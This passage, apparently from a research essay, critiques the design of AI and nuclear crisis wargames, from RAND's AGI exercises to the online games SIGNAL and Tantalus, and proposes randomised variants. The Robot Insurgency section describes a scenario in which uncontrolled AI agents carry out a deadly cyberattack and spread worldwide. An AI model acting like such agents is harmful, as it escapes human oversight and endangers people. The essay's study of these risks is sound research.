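RAND runs its Day After AGI exercises for a more practical purpose, to find out what the US government will wish it had prepared when an AI crisis comes. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* traces the format to earlier studies of nuclear proliferation. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine AGI scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds.

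Each exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation. Between 10 and 16 people typically play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players hear a briefing, discuss it and recommend a response. A second briefing then describes new events. RAND writes both briefings in advance and nobody plays China, so the players' choices don't affect what happens next. The exercises therefore lack one of the four features in Lin-Greenberg and colleagues' definition of a wargame.

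#### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario about a race with China. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has already built what it considers AGI and asks the government for support.

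Players who thought that AGI would give its first owner an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, even though it would bypass the government's usual procedures. They also gave more serious thought to options that would help American AI but make relations between the United States and China less stable. Players' advice also depended on how much time they thought was left before AGI, which depended on what they meant by the term. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

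This is the pattern one would expect if belief in a lasting advantage invites attack. But RAND didn't give the players their beliefs. They arrived with them, or formed them during the discussion, and at least three stories fit what happened:

- The belief led to the advice. A player who thinks that second place means permanent defeat will accept more risk to avoid it.
- The advice came first. A player who already wanted to confront China found that a lasting advantage made a good argument for doing so.
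- Something else caused both. Someone who has spent twenty years planning for war with China may be quicker than a diplomat to believe in decisive advantages and also quicker to recommend force.

RAND's way of collecting data makes it harder to separate what players believed from what they recommended, because the evidence for both comes from the same conversation. In this series, notetakers write down the discussion, and analysts then work out which judgments the advice depended on. A player who argued loudly for action would probably also sound like a firm believer in the first-mover advantage.

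RAND could turn Two Moonshots into an experiment with a small change. It could write two versions of the intelligence report, one concluding that the first country to reach AGI will stay ahead for decades and the other that rivals will catch up within a year, and randomly assign half the committees to each. Six runs would be too few, because each committee counts as one unit. Suppose all three committees with the first version recommended confrontation and none of the other three did. If the report made no difference, random assignment of the same six committees would still produce a split that complete, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. The 52 runs that Girven counted would have made a respectable experiment if RAND had used them all on one scenario.

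#### Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of RAND's other published scenario from 2025, in which the players must respond to a cyberattack without knowing who is behind it. The attack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out and are spreading around the world.

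The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They realised they couldn't do all of these, since it is hard to mobilise against a country while asking for its help. Players also said not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses.

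An exploratory game can reveal risks such as an AI accident starting a war between two governments that would both prefer to fight the AI. The players saw this risk themselves, and in all four runs they wanted a back channel to Beijing set up in advance.

The players were uncertain about China in the first turn and cooperated with it in the second. The two turns do not work as a before-and-after experiment, though, because the second briefing both reveals the culprit and makes the threat far worse. The players may have turned to China because they knew it was innocent, or because the problem had become too big for one country.

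Comparing the four runs doesn't help either, because the players were so different. In the third run, 11 of the 12 were analysts, nine of them junior. In the fourth, all 11 were current or former government officials. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion. If the fourth group had been more cautious than the third, the reason could have been government experience, the scenario changes or chance.

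Smith and colleagues say that future players may get the means to identify an attacker quickly. If RAND gave this capability to a randomly chosen half of the groups, it could find out whether faster attribution prevents escalation against the wrong country. Random assignment would also help with a scenario exercise proposed by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to test when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI effort (CNAS, 2026). One run would show only what one group decided. To learn when such groups intervene, the organisers would need many runs, with the Chinese project randomly set to be either close to success or years away from it.

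### Why did no team wait?

In almost every game of Intelligence Rising, the facilitator explicitly asked the team about to deploy top-level AI whether it wanted to delay. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though nearly every game had at least one team that campaigned for AI safety and some players had agreed earlier to pause development.

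If "almost every game" means about 40 games, and the facilitators remember correctly, chance is an unlikely explanation for the lack of delays. Had teams been willing to delay in even 10% of such games, the probability of seeing no delay in 40 would have been only about 1.5%. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence of how these players behaved in this game, but it doesn't show why. The rules, the facilitators or the players could each be the reason.

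Under the rules, a team that waits near the end of the session may lose, because a rival may deploy on the same turn and there is no later turn in which caution could help. A real company would still exist the following year and would have to deal with the consequences of an accident.

The facilitators may also have influenced the choice, since they judged how safe each system was and narrated how the world ended up. Games lasted between four and five hours on average, and by the time the question came, everyone was waiting for the finale, so players may have taken the question as a formality. The simulation based on *AI 2027*, a forecast of superhuman AI by the end of 2027, raises a similar concern. As *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* explains, players start from the forecast's rapid pace of development, and a member of the team behind it guides the game.

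Most players came to the games through word of mouth among people interested in AI risk. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Such people might be unusually careful, which would make the result more worrying. But they may also have played AI companies as recklessly as they believe real ones behave, deploying in the game even if they would delay in real life.

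A researcher could separate these explanations by varying three things at random:

- whether the game ends on a known turn or may continue
- whether the facilitator improvises the question or the team reads it on a printed card
- whether players should run the company as they personally would, or as they think its real executives would

With eight versions and 40 games, each version would be played only five times, but every comparison could still use all 40 games, with 20 on each side. Random assignment can't give volunteers executive experience, so the researcher would also have to recruit some people who have run companies and randomly assign them separately. No team has ever chosen to wait, so a yes-or-no measure of waiting might be "no" in all eight versions. Counting the safety projects a team has finished when it deploys would reveal smaller differences.

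## Randomised crisis games with teams of experts

Other researchers have run crisis games with random assignment, using teams of officers, officials and academics. Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) tests whether a military retaliates less when it loses a drone than when it loses a crew. The largest study, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), concerns cyberattacks on nuclear command. In the games behind *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, players either knew or did not know how much AI a rival's military used. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave teams an AI-controlled weapon during a stand-off with China.

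None of these games is about an AI race. Each varies a weapon, a vulnerability or what teams know about a rival's systems after a crisis has begun, and no team is ahead or behind in developing AI. Their results apply to AI races only by analogy, and the analogy is closer for some claims than for others.

### How the games work

A typical game goes like this:

1. The researcher recruits people who know the field, divides them at random into teams of about three to six, and assigns the teams to arms.
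2. Every team hears the same account of a crisis. It plays one decision-making body, usually a national cabinet, and its members take roles such as head of state or minister of defence.
3. Each team reads the one fact that differs between arms.
4. The team argues for a fixed time and writes a single response plan. The form may ask for free text, offer a list of actions to tick, or both.
5. Notetakers record the discussion. Afterward the players answer questions, often alone, so that the researcher can compare the team's plan with what its members thought.

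The third step needs care because, as Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021) explain in *Wargaming as a Methodology*, the game is useless if players overlook the information being tested, but they may change how they play if they see that it is the whole point. Schneider and colleagues gave every team two sheets, one about its ability to hack the rival and one about the rival's ability to hack it. When neither side could hack the other, teams still got two sheets stating this. Facilitators read from a script and could add nothing to it.

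| Study | Players | Whom they play | Fact that differs | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin-Greenberg | 28 in 7 teams | Planners at a US air operations centre | Whether the lost aircraft had a crew | One-sided |
| Schneider and colleagues | 580 in 115 teams | Cabinet of a fictional nuclear state | Who can hack whose nuclear command | One-sided |
| CSIS | 29, with a separate room for each arm | Advisers to a fictional nuclear state | Whether the extent of the rival's AI is known | 1.5-sided |
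| Lamparth and colleagues | 214 in 48 teams | Deputies who advise the US president | AI weapon's accuracy, crew's training, China's posture | One-sided |

This format suits decisions that groups make together in real life, when the researcher can recruit a few dozen or a few hundred experts and wants to hear their reasons. It works poorly for testing many treatments, because each added treatment requires more teams.

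Players also take in more than survey respondents do. Schneider and colleagues gave people the same scenario in either an online version of their game or a survey, then tested their understanding. Among players, 97.5% answered correctly, compared with 73% of survey respondents. If a quarter of a sample gets the basic facts wrong, even a strong treatment can look weak.

### One-sided and 1.5-sided designs

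In a one-sided game, a team responds only to a briefing. Lin-Greenberg chose this design to avoid umpires and the bias they can introduce. Schneider and colleagues also wanted to compare plans from games they ran years apart and on different continents. The design also makes each team a separate unit of randomisation.

A one-move game ends before anyone can respond to the players' decisions, so, like RAND's exercises, it falls short of the definition of a wargame that Lin-Greenberg and colleagues proposed. Schneider and colleagues worried that players with a single move would do something drastic that they would never do early in a real crisis. That worry eased because teams wrote conditional plans ("if they do this, we will do that"), and many players who had not used their cyber weapon explained that they were saving it. Still, Schechter and colleagues accept that the design is better suited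 to studying immediate reactions than how a crisis builds up.

CSIS used a 1.5-sided design. Over three rounds, players faced a rival called Purple State without knowing that the organisers had scripted all its moves. Players had to consider how Purple might react and keep some options in reserve, but they all saw the same events, so the experimental arms remained comparable. However, Purple escalated whatever the players did, so those who tried diplomacy in the first round found in the second that it had failed. Their later choices show how experts treat a rival that no concession will stop, and a rival in a real crisis may behave differently.

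A fixed script would cause the same problem in an AI race game, because players facing a rival that always accelerates would learn that restraint is useless. One compromise is a branching script, in which the rival pauses for a round if the team has just paused and otherwise accelerates. Every team then faces the same rule, but can still influence what the rival does.

A one-sided game is enough to study a first reaction, such as whether a board cancels a safety test when it hears of a rival's breakthrough. A researcher needs people playing both sides to learn whether an agreement between two companies would last.

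### Losing a drone or losing a crew

*Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) dates the first of these studies to autumn 2017, before Iran shot down an American drone in 2019. All the players had military experience. In the scenario, a fictional state called Katunia shoots down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, an American ally, and the wreckage falls on Katunian territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander.

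None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike. They proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights, a higher state of alert or a show of force. All three teams that had lost a crew recommended strikes, and two of them also wanted to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

Lin-Greenberg considers seven teams too few for statistical inference and treats them more like case studies. But all three teams in the crewed group ordered strikes, and none of the other four did. If the same three teams would have ordered strikes whatever they had read, an unrestricted random assignment would have put exactly those three in the crewed group only one time in 35. It is therefore fairly likely that the briefing made a difference, though seven teams are too few to show how large the difference would be among other officers.

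It is less clear which part of the briefing mattered. The crewed plane had people in it, they died, and the plane cost about $17 million, compared with $4 million for a Predator. Price was probably not the reason, since the teams that lost a crew never discussed it. To separate the crew's presence from their deaths, Lin-Greenberg gave a similar story to 158 US military officers in a survey experiment. In some versions the pilot died, and in others the pilot was safe or a prisoner. Officers chose harsher responses than they did for a drone even when the pilot survived. This is a good use of a survey after a game, because researchers can test separately the parts of the briefing that could explain a large difference seen in the game, and compare the results with the reasons players gave.

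The drone games matter for AI races because rivals could attack either machines or people. Delaney's list of possible attacks on an AI project includes cyberattacks and the assassination of researchers. As with the drone, a government might respond mildly to sabotage that wrecks only computers. However, one player called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset", and few officials would describe a data centre that way if their country's lead depended on it.

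Mild retaliation can also invite more attacks. Lin-Greenberg reports that in another wargame, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected little retaliation. A state that is behind in AI might reason the same way about hacking a rival's training run.

### Hacking a rival's nuclear command

Schneider and colleagues wanted to know whether a country that fears for its nuclear weapons would use them first. Players govern Our State, which has the same economy and armed forces as its neighbour, Other State. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a disputed region and takes control of the region. In the second, it invades Our State and considers a nuclear first strike. Teams write a plan for each scenario, and their choices in the first don't affect the second.

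The treatment concerns the network through which leaders receive warnings and order nuclear launches. Some teams have an "exploit", a way to hack Other State's network and stop it from launching for an unknown length of time. Some have a "vulnerability", which lets Other State do the same to them. A team can have either, both or neither, which gives four arms.

| What the team reads | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used its exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
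|---|---|---|---|
| It can hack the rival and is safe itself | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Each can hack the other | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Only the rival can hack | 28% | No exploit | 0% |
| Neither can hack | 28% | No exploit | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, vulnerability on its own gave teams no immediate incentive to pre-empt. It seems to have encouraged restraint instead. In that arm, 60% of players said after the first scenario that vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48% said so after the second. Several said this was because they doubted their own weapons would work.

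In the second scenario, 43 teams described attacks on Other State's nuclear forces in their written plans. Of these, 39 included the hacking exploit, and 19 of those 39 combined it with other means, such as air strikes or special forces.

The difference in the nuclear alerts column may be due to chance. About 40% of the teams with an exploit raised their alert level, compared with 28% of the rest. With 115 teams split roughly in half, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in five. The evidence on nuclear use is stronger. All of the roughly ten teams that used nuclear weapons had an exploit. If the exploit had made no difference, a split that one-sided would happen well under 1% of the time.

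#### Was it overconfidence?

Schneider and colleagues attribute the pattern to overconfidence. They point out that the two sheets used nearly the same hedged language, yet players trusted their own cyber weapon and played down the rival's. But the sheets differed slightly: players read that their own exploit had a high probability of success, but that Other State *assessed* its attack to have one. Players may reasonably have discounted a rival's opinion of its own weapons.

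The teams that had no exploit provide better evidence for overconfidence. In the second scenario, a little over 30% of them included one in their plan anyway, with no information about whether it would work. This also blurs the comparison, because part of the control group behaved as if it had received the treatment. Designers of an AI race game should expect some teams to invent a secret project if they read that they are a year behind.

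Worryingly, some teams responded to vulnerability by giving launch authority to lower commanders or automatic systems, to protect their ability to retaliate. One team ordered its commanders to launch a nuclear retaliation even if Other State had only hacked the network. Schneider and colleagues quote these ideas from individual written plans but do not compare how often they appeared in each arm. The plans show that experienced people will consider such measures, but not how often they do so.

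#### Why "quasi-experimental"?

Schneider and colleagues call their study quasi-experimental, a term that usually means a study without random assignment, although they did assign teams at random. The label probably reflects the other differences between games. They ran the game 12 times in 11 places, with nuclear engineers at one event, graduate students at others, and Indian and Pakistani experts in Thailand. Some teams had their own room, some shared one, and some played online. Schechter and colleagues treat "experimental" as a matter of degree and accept looser control in return for a wider range of players.

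As long as every event included a mix of experimental arms, this variety of participants adds noise to the comparison but does not bias it. It also helps a little, because a pattern that appears across such a mixed group is less likely to be peculiar to one profession.

The treatment was also extreme. Schneider and colleagues admit that a single hack could disable a whole nuclear force only if its network were highly centralised and had few backups. They chose this worst case deliberately, because if it had no effect, they could rule out an effect from weaker attacks.

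*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) develops the point about networks into a theory. An attacker has more reason to strike deliberately at a network that has a few large hubs and is separate from conventional forces, because the effect is likely to be large and lasting. The attacker can't be confident of that effect against a network with many small nodes and routes. If nuclear and conventional forces share the network, however, an attacker may damage nuclear command without meaning to, or the network's complexity may cause an accident. The same game could test part of this theory by telling half of the teams with an exploit that the rival's network depends on two hubs, and the other half that it has hundreds of nodes.

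#### From nuclear command to data centres

In an AI race, the counterpart of an exploit would be a reliable way to sabotage a rival's training run. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of such sabotage to hold the great powers back. The nuclear games partly support this view. Teams that were vulnerable to an exploit but had none of their own became more cautious, and in the first scenario teams used their exploit about half as often if the rival had one too. But once the crisis turned violent, nine out of ten teams whose rival also had an exploit used theirs. Mutual sabotage might therefore deter rivals in peacetime but fail in a violent crisis, when they need it most.

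The comparison fails because the motives differ. Other State had already invaded and was considering a nuclear strike, so the players were trying to survive the next few days. An attack in that situation is pre-emptive, because the enemy seems about to attack. The game gives players no reason to launch a preventive attack, which is what a state losing an AI race would be considering. Its rival would have done nothing violent but might be too strong to resist in a year or two.

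### Knowing or not knowing a rival's AI

The CSIS games of early 2023 are closer in subject to AI races, because their two arms differed in what players knew about a rival's use of AI. Each player had at least ten years of national security experience and acted for Green State, whose ally was in a maritime dispute with Purple State. Both Green and Purple had nuclear weapons. In one arm, an intelligence estimate described how far Purple had built AI into its military and government, while in the other the extent was unknown.

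The first round was a crisis without fighting, and each player picked three responses from a menu of 24. In the second, Purple's missiles hit an airfield and a naval base in the allied country and killed four advisers from Green. In the third, Purple attacked Green's own satellites, radars and bomber bases and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

CSIS concluded that AI capabilities had "no observable effect on strategy". There was no significant difference in the mix of responses, in how forceful they were, in which parts of Purple's military network players wanted to hit, or in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation after the second and third rounds. The third round did produce one significant difference in the use of conventional force, with players who knew about Purple's AI preferring limited strikes and the others choosing a more aggressive but still non-nuclear response.

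Both the exception and the null results are weak evidence, because each arm deliberated as a group. CSIS assigned individuals at random, then put the two arms in separate rooms, each with a facilitator. The effect of the treatment therefore can't be separated from the effects of anything particular to one room, such as a forceful general or the facilitator's tone. For example, the players who did not know about Purple's AI came to favour "escalating to de-escalate", an idea that one persuasive person could have spread to the rest of the group.

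CSIS held two exercises. Even if each had a separate room for each arm, there were only four independent groups, not 29 independent players. With four groups, the most lopsided result possible would arise by chance at least one time in three. If the treatment had no effect, six tests at the usual 5% threshold would also produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time, even if the players had decided independently.

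The experiment would have been much more useful if each player had read the estimate and written down a choice before anyone spoke. This simple change would have produced 29 independent answers. Asking the players again after the discussion would have shown how it changed their choices.

The study slightly supports Kreps's case for transparency. In the discussions, players who did not know about Purple's AI wanted both sides to understand each other's capabilities better. But CSIS describes the known capabilities as balanced, so players who knew about them also knew they were not behind. A test of transparency needs a third arm in which players learn for certain that the rival is ahead. It also needs a rival whose AI is still improving, because Purple's AI was already a finished part of its forces and would not have become stronger with time.

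### An AI weapon near Taiwan

Lamparth and colleagues mainly compare people with language models, but their games with human players are also an experiment on their own. An archive record by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, appears to describe the same game and lists players from government, the military, industry and academia.

The scenario takes place in 2026. Chinese militia boats crowd an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait and fire on a helicopter. The commander asks for permission to use a new AI system that can choose targets and fire without a human and would make the ships' defences 25–30% more effective. The players act as deputy cabinet officials and advise the president on whether to allow the system and when the ships may shoot.

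In this first move, the games vary in how often the system assesses threats correctly (70–85% or 95–99% of the time) and in how its crew has been trained (basic training or extensive practice under stress). Before the second move, the president switches the system on regardless of the team's advice, and it kills Chinese fishermen. Some teams then learn that China wants to use the moment to take control around Taiwan, while others learn that it wants to preserve the status quo.

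Accuracy and training had no detected effect on what teams recommended. China's posture did have an effect. It is tempting to conclude that officials care more about a rival's intentions than about whether their own AI works, but there are three reasons for caution:

- The treatments came at different moments and affected different choices. Accuracy and training could change the firing orders in the first move, while posture could change the national response in the second. The game never set them against each other.
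- The posture treatment contained more than intentions. In the hostile version, China claims the seas around Taiwan and moves to control flights. In the other, it calls for calm and its boats withdraw from the carrier group. Teams may have reacted to what China did, whatever they thought it wanted.
- Accuracy took up one line in a long briefing about ships, aircraft and diplomacy, and some teams may not have given it much thought. With about 24 teams on each side, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

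Teams were fairly consistent from one move to the next. Those that chose aggressive options in the first move chose them again in the second 94% of the time, compared with 65% for teams that began with calming options. This is a correlation, and Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their classification of actions as aggressive or calming is subjective. Still, it suggests that teams differ in temperament, which is a good reason to have more than one or two teams in each arm.

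Of the four studies' findings, the accuracy result comes closest to supporting the claim that competitors will accept unsafe AI under pressure. If teams are as willing to use a system that misjudges up to 30% of threats as one that misjudges at most 5%, Brundage's worry about weakening safeguards would look more serious. But the pressure in the game came from boats rather than a competitor's progress. The system had passed all its required tests, and no team could gain time by skipping one. A small change would make the game more like a race. Half of the teams would read that China will deploy a similar system within a month, and every team would choose between using its own system now and testing it for another three months.

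### What recorded discussion adds

A response plan records what a team decided but not how close the decision was. In one of Lin-Greenberg's three crewed teams, a cyber operations officer wanted to move forces into position and hold fire, an aviator wanted to hit one missile site, and an Army officer wanted to destroy a whole company of them. Another teammate feared that a response could lead to war. The team settled on a single site, and it appears in the results simply as one of three that ordered strikes. In one of the nuclear games, a player who had been head of state wrote of being "overruled and impeached" for wanting to use nuclear weapons, a disagreement that the team's plan alone would not have shown.

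Teams' discussions can also help explain a null result. If Lamparth and colleagues counted how many teams mentioned the weapon's accuracy, they could distinguish teams that considered and dismissed it from teams that never noticed it. If most teams never noticed it, the null result would be a finding about the briefing rather than about officials.

The records of these games depend on what notetakers choose to write down, so Lin-Greenberg had the notetakers ask every team the same questions after the game. Schechter and colleagues see little analytic value in facilitators' notes unless the facilitators are extensively trained and have a standard way to code behaviour.

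People also don't always state their motives. Lin-Greenberg treats silence about a motive as a sign that it mattered less, but notes that players who had lost a crew never used the word "vengeance", perhaps because their legal training discourages such talk. Executives in an AI race game might be just as reluctant to say that they want to win, and talk about responsibility instead. Full recordings would help, and so would having the transcripts coded by people who don't know what the researcher hopes to find.

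In a study of preventive attack, a team's reasons matter as much as its decision. If a team sabotages a rival's data centre after its members talked about a lead they could never close, the attack fits the theory that fear of permanent defeat causes war. If they were angry about stolen research, the attack is ordinary retaliation and would probably have happened without a race.

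## Online wargames with hundreds of players

Schneider and colleagues needed 12 events in 11 places to recruit 115 teams. Researchers can run several hundred games in much less time by moving the game to a web browser. Three strangers take one country each and play against each other for about an hour, while software applies the rules and records every move.

Unlike in a one-sided game, players face opponents who think, bluff and retaliate. But these games lose most of what made the expert games informative. Few players are experts, and because nobody argues with teammates, there is little record of players' reasons. Players can also make only the moves programmed into the game. Unless it includes a merger option or a chat window, for example, a board can't propose a merger instead of skipping a safety test.

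*Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-way conflict between analysis, realism and engagement. Giving players more options keeps them interested, but researchers then need more games to find a clear effect. Cutting options makes the analysis easier, until the game gets so dull that players click at random. This is a particular danger online, because careless moves look the same as considered ones in the dataset.

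The two main examples, SIGNAL and Tantalus, come from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and the University of California, Berkeley. SIGNAL varies the nuclear weapons players have, and Tantalus varies the threats they can make. Neither game is about AI, so they apply to AI races only by analogy.

### How SIGNAL works

SIGNAL has three countries, Green, Purple and Orange, on a map of hexagons. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons, while Orange gets extra resources and a bonus point instead. Small independent states between them have oil, iron, precious metals or food, which the players need to build and expand.

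The countries are fictional because players otherwise act out what they think a real government would do. Reddie and colleagues report that players at first still treated a large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, though neither had a label.

A game lasts five rounds, and each round has three phases:

1. **Signalling.** Players place up to 12 tokens on hexagons where they might act, and pay to lay up to eight action cards face down. The back of a card shows whether it is nuclear, conventional or for building, but not exactly what it does. A player who uses every token must be bluffing with at least four. Meanwhile, players can trade, threaten and form alliances in public or private chat.
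2. **Action.** Players take turns in a random order to carry out the actions they have prepared, or hold them back.
3. **Upkeep.** The software works out income, food supplies and scores.

Players score points for the value of their towns and bases, the resources they control and keeping their home territory, all measured relative to the other two players. The scoring is zero-sum, but two players can still do well together at the expense of the third. According to Letchford and colleagues, a nuclear attack costs about as much as other military actions, and the rules add no penalty for it. They wanted any taboo against nuclear weapons to come from the players.

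### Do smaller nuclear weapons make nuclear war likelier?

*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) used SIGNAL to study "tailored" nuclear weapons, which have a low yield or a special effect. Some strategists think these weapons prevent war because a threat to use them is believable. Others think they make war more likely because leaders would be less reluctant to use them.

In the 209 control games, Green and Purple had only high-yield weapons, which each permanently destroy six hexagons. In the 216 treatment games, they also had a low-yield weapon that destroys one hexagon and an electromagnetic weapon that disables the buildings on one hexagon.

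Nuclear use did not differ significantly between the control and treatment games. The published regression implies that players used nuclear weapons in 152 control games and 158 treatment games, or 73% of each. With this many games, the true effect could still be anything from a fall of about eight percentage points to a rise of about nine. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

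Reddie and Goldblum also analyse nuclear use by the 850 players who had nuclear weapons, but this adds no independent evidence. Entering each game's outcome twice, once for Green and once for Purple, would give the same statistics. In any case, the unit of randomisation is the game rather than the player.

They then put the same question to 208 people in a survey experiment. Respondents advised a leader through a crisis that moved from a rival's plan for a nearby military base to a cyberattack by an unknown attacker and finally to a nuclear threat. They could recommend any number of responses. This time, tailored weapons made a large and statistically significant difference.

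| Outcome | Game: high-yield only | Game: tailored too | Survey: high-yield only | Survey: tailored too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear use | 73% | 73% | 33% | 64% |
| Use of a high-yield weapon | 71% | 69% | 33% | 20% |
| Nuclear use before the last round | 61% | 66% | n/a | n/a |
| Nuclear use ranked as first choice | n/a | n/a | 9% | 15% |

All these percentages follow from the published regressions. The first two figures in the first column should be equal, since control players had no other nuclear weapon. They differ by three games, probably because of a coding error.

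### Why the game and the survey disagreed

Nuclear use was already so common in the game that it had little room to rise, but that explains at most part of the result. The survey treatment multiplied the odds of nuclear use by about 3.7. The same effect in the game would have raised nuclear use from 73% to 91%, and 425 games were enough to detect that increase.

The studies also count nuclear use differently. A game counts as nuclear if either armed player uses a nuclear weapon, while each survey answer comes from one person. If two people independently behaved as the survey respondents did, the treatment would raise the chance that at least one of them used a nuclear weapon from 55% to 87%. Counting pairs therefore helps to explain why the game's figures were higher, but not why the effect of the treatment disappeared.

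*Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories* (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023) suggests that the game showed no effect because Green and Purple were evenly matched. That might be true, but respondents and their fictional rival were evenly matched in the survey too, so an even match can't explain why the game and survey results differed.

The survey's list of responses is a more plausible explanation. The treatment group saw three nuclear options where the control group saw one, and people could tick extra boxes without penalty. In SIGNAL, by contrast, players have to pay for each card, and each card takes up one of eight places. Some of the increase in the survey may therefore reflect the longer list. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only people whose first choice was nuclear, the gap shrank to 9% against 15% and was no longer significant, which supports this explanation.

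Tailored nuclear weapons are supposed to be attractive because they kill fewer civilians, but the hexagons on SIGNAL's map contain no civilians whom players would feel bad about killing. SIGNAL players showed little reluctance to use high-yield weapons. Of the 158 treatment games that went nuclear, 149 included a high-yield attack and only nine involved tailored weapons alone. In the survey, by contrast, 46 of the 67 people in the treatment group who recommended nuclear use chose only tailored weapons. People who feel they shouldn't use a large bomb can use a smaller one instead, but SIGNAL players seem not to have felt that way.

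Both explanations are testable. The survey could offer everyone a single nuclear option and ask about the type of weapon afterward. The game could show casualties after each strike, or take points from all three players when someone destroys a city.

The same question will come up in AI race games, because states might have mild ways to sabotage a rival as well as violent ones. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a government that can quietly corrupt a training run is more likely to attack than one that can only bomb the data centre. A survey might show a big effect because the quiet option looks harmless on a list, while a game might show none because players were bombing data centres anyway. The researcher could sensibly run a few control games first. If three-quarters of them already end in bombing, the rules probably penalise force too little for the quiet option to make a difference.

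### What goes wrong online

SIGNAL needed three people at once, which was hard to arrange. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) reports that the game had thousands of players, yet many complained of waiting several minutes without finding a match. The team started announcing times to play, and staff took turns being ready to log in when somebody was waiting. This kept visitors happy, but the researchers had to discard games that included project members. Most of the games in the research came from paid participants, though about a third of all players were unpaid members of the public.

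Players also drop out of online wargames. When a player lost their connection, SIGNAL paused and let the others wait or continue with a computer-controlled replacement. Reddie and Goldblum kept only games that lasted at least three rounds and that all three players finished.

This rule is reasonable but risky, because the treatment can affect whether players quit. Suppose players who lose six hexagons to a nuclear attack tend to quit, while players who lose one carry on. The rule would then remove more nuclear games from the control group than from the treatment group, making the comparison unfair. An AI race game could have the same problem if players leave once a rival has an unbeatable lead. Researchers should report how many games started and how many ended early in each group, and their analysis should include what happened before anyone left.

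Some players stay in the game but ignore its goal. Letchford and colleagues saw players fire nuclear weapons at random, provoke others for fun, or try to arrange a peaceful three-way tie, which the scoring made impossible. The players who sought a tie are hard to classify because they ignored the goal but behaved rather like diplomats. A researcher who removes "irrational" games after seeing the results could easily remove the peaceful ones. It is safer to write the exclusion rules beforehand and base them on something neutral, such as failing a test of the instructions.

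Players also knew that SIGNAL would end after round five, so nobody could retaliate against an attack made in that round. Reddie and Goldblum therefore repeated their analysis without each game's last round. Nuclear use fell to 61% in the control group and 66% in the treatment group, because 41 of the 310 nuclear games had involved nuclear use only in that round. The gap between the groups grew to five points, but chance alone would produce a gap that wide about three times in ten.

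Smaller weapons may affect when players use nuclear weapons more than whether they do. In a preliminary analysis by Reinhardt and colleagues, games with conflict escalated faster if players had tailored weapons, and games without those weapons stayed non-nuclear for longer. They present this only as an illustration, but it is a good reason to record the round in which an attack happens. In an AI race, delaying an attack by even a few months could give governments time to negotiate.

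Scoring is the most serious problem in using these games to estimate how common attacks would be. SIGNAL rewards players for doing better than their neighbours and penalises force only lightly, so its 73% figure doesn't estimate how often real crises would go nuclear. Expert teams in the study by Schneider and colleagues used nuclear weapons far less often, but they had a different scenario and no score to maximise. Comparisons between two arms of an experiment can still be valid under scoring that encourages aggression, because both arms share it.

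### How Tantalus makes deterrence visible

Deterrence means discouraging an action by threatening to punish it. If Purple threatens Green and Green does not attack, Green may have been deterred or may never have planned an attack. SIGNAL recorded some hints, such as when a player prepared a card and then took it back, but the player might have done so because of a threat, a better offer or a change of plan.

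Tantalus, a three-player game about cyber conflict, deals with this by splitting each turn. Sandia Lab News' *Researchers develop tantalizing method to study cyberdeterrence* (2024) lists four phases:

1. **Planning.** Each player chooses an action, such as building up industry or attacking a rival by cyber, conventional or nuclear means.
2. **Threats.** Players can threaten each other with punishment for particular actions.
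3. **Revision.** A player whose planned action matches a threat can keep it or change it.
4. **Execution.** The software carries out the final choices.

If a player plans an attack, receives a threat and switches to something else, the log records both the planned attack and when the player dropped it. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, regard this window between plan and action as the game's main innovation.

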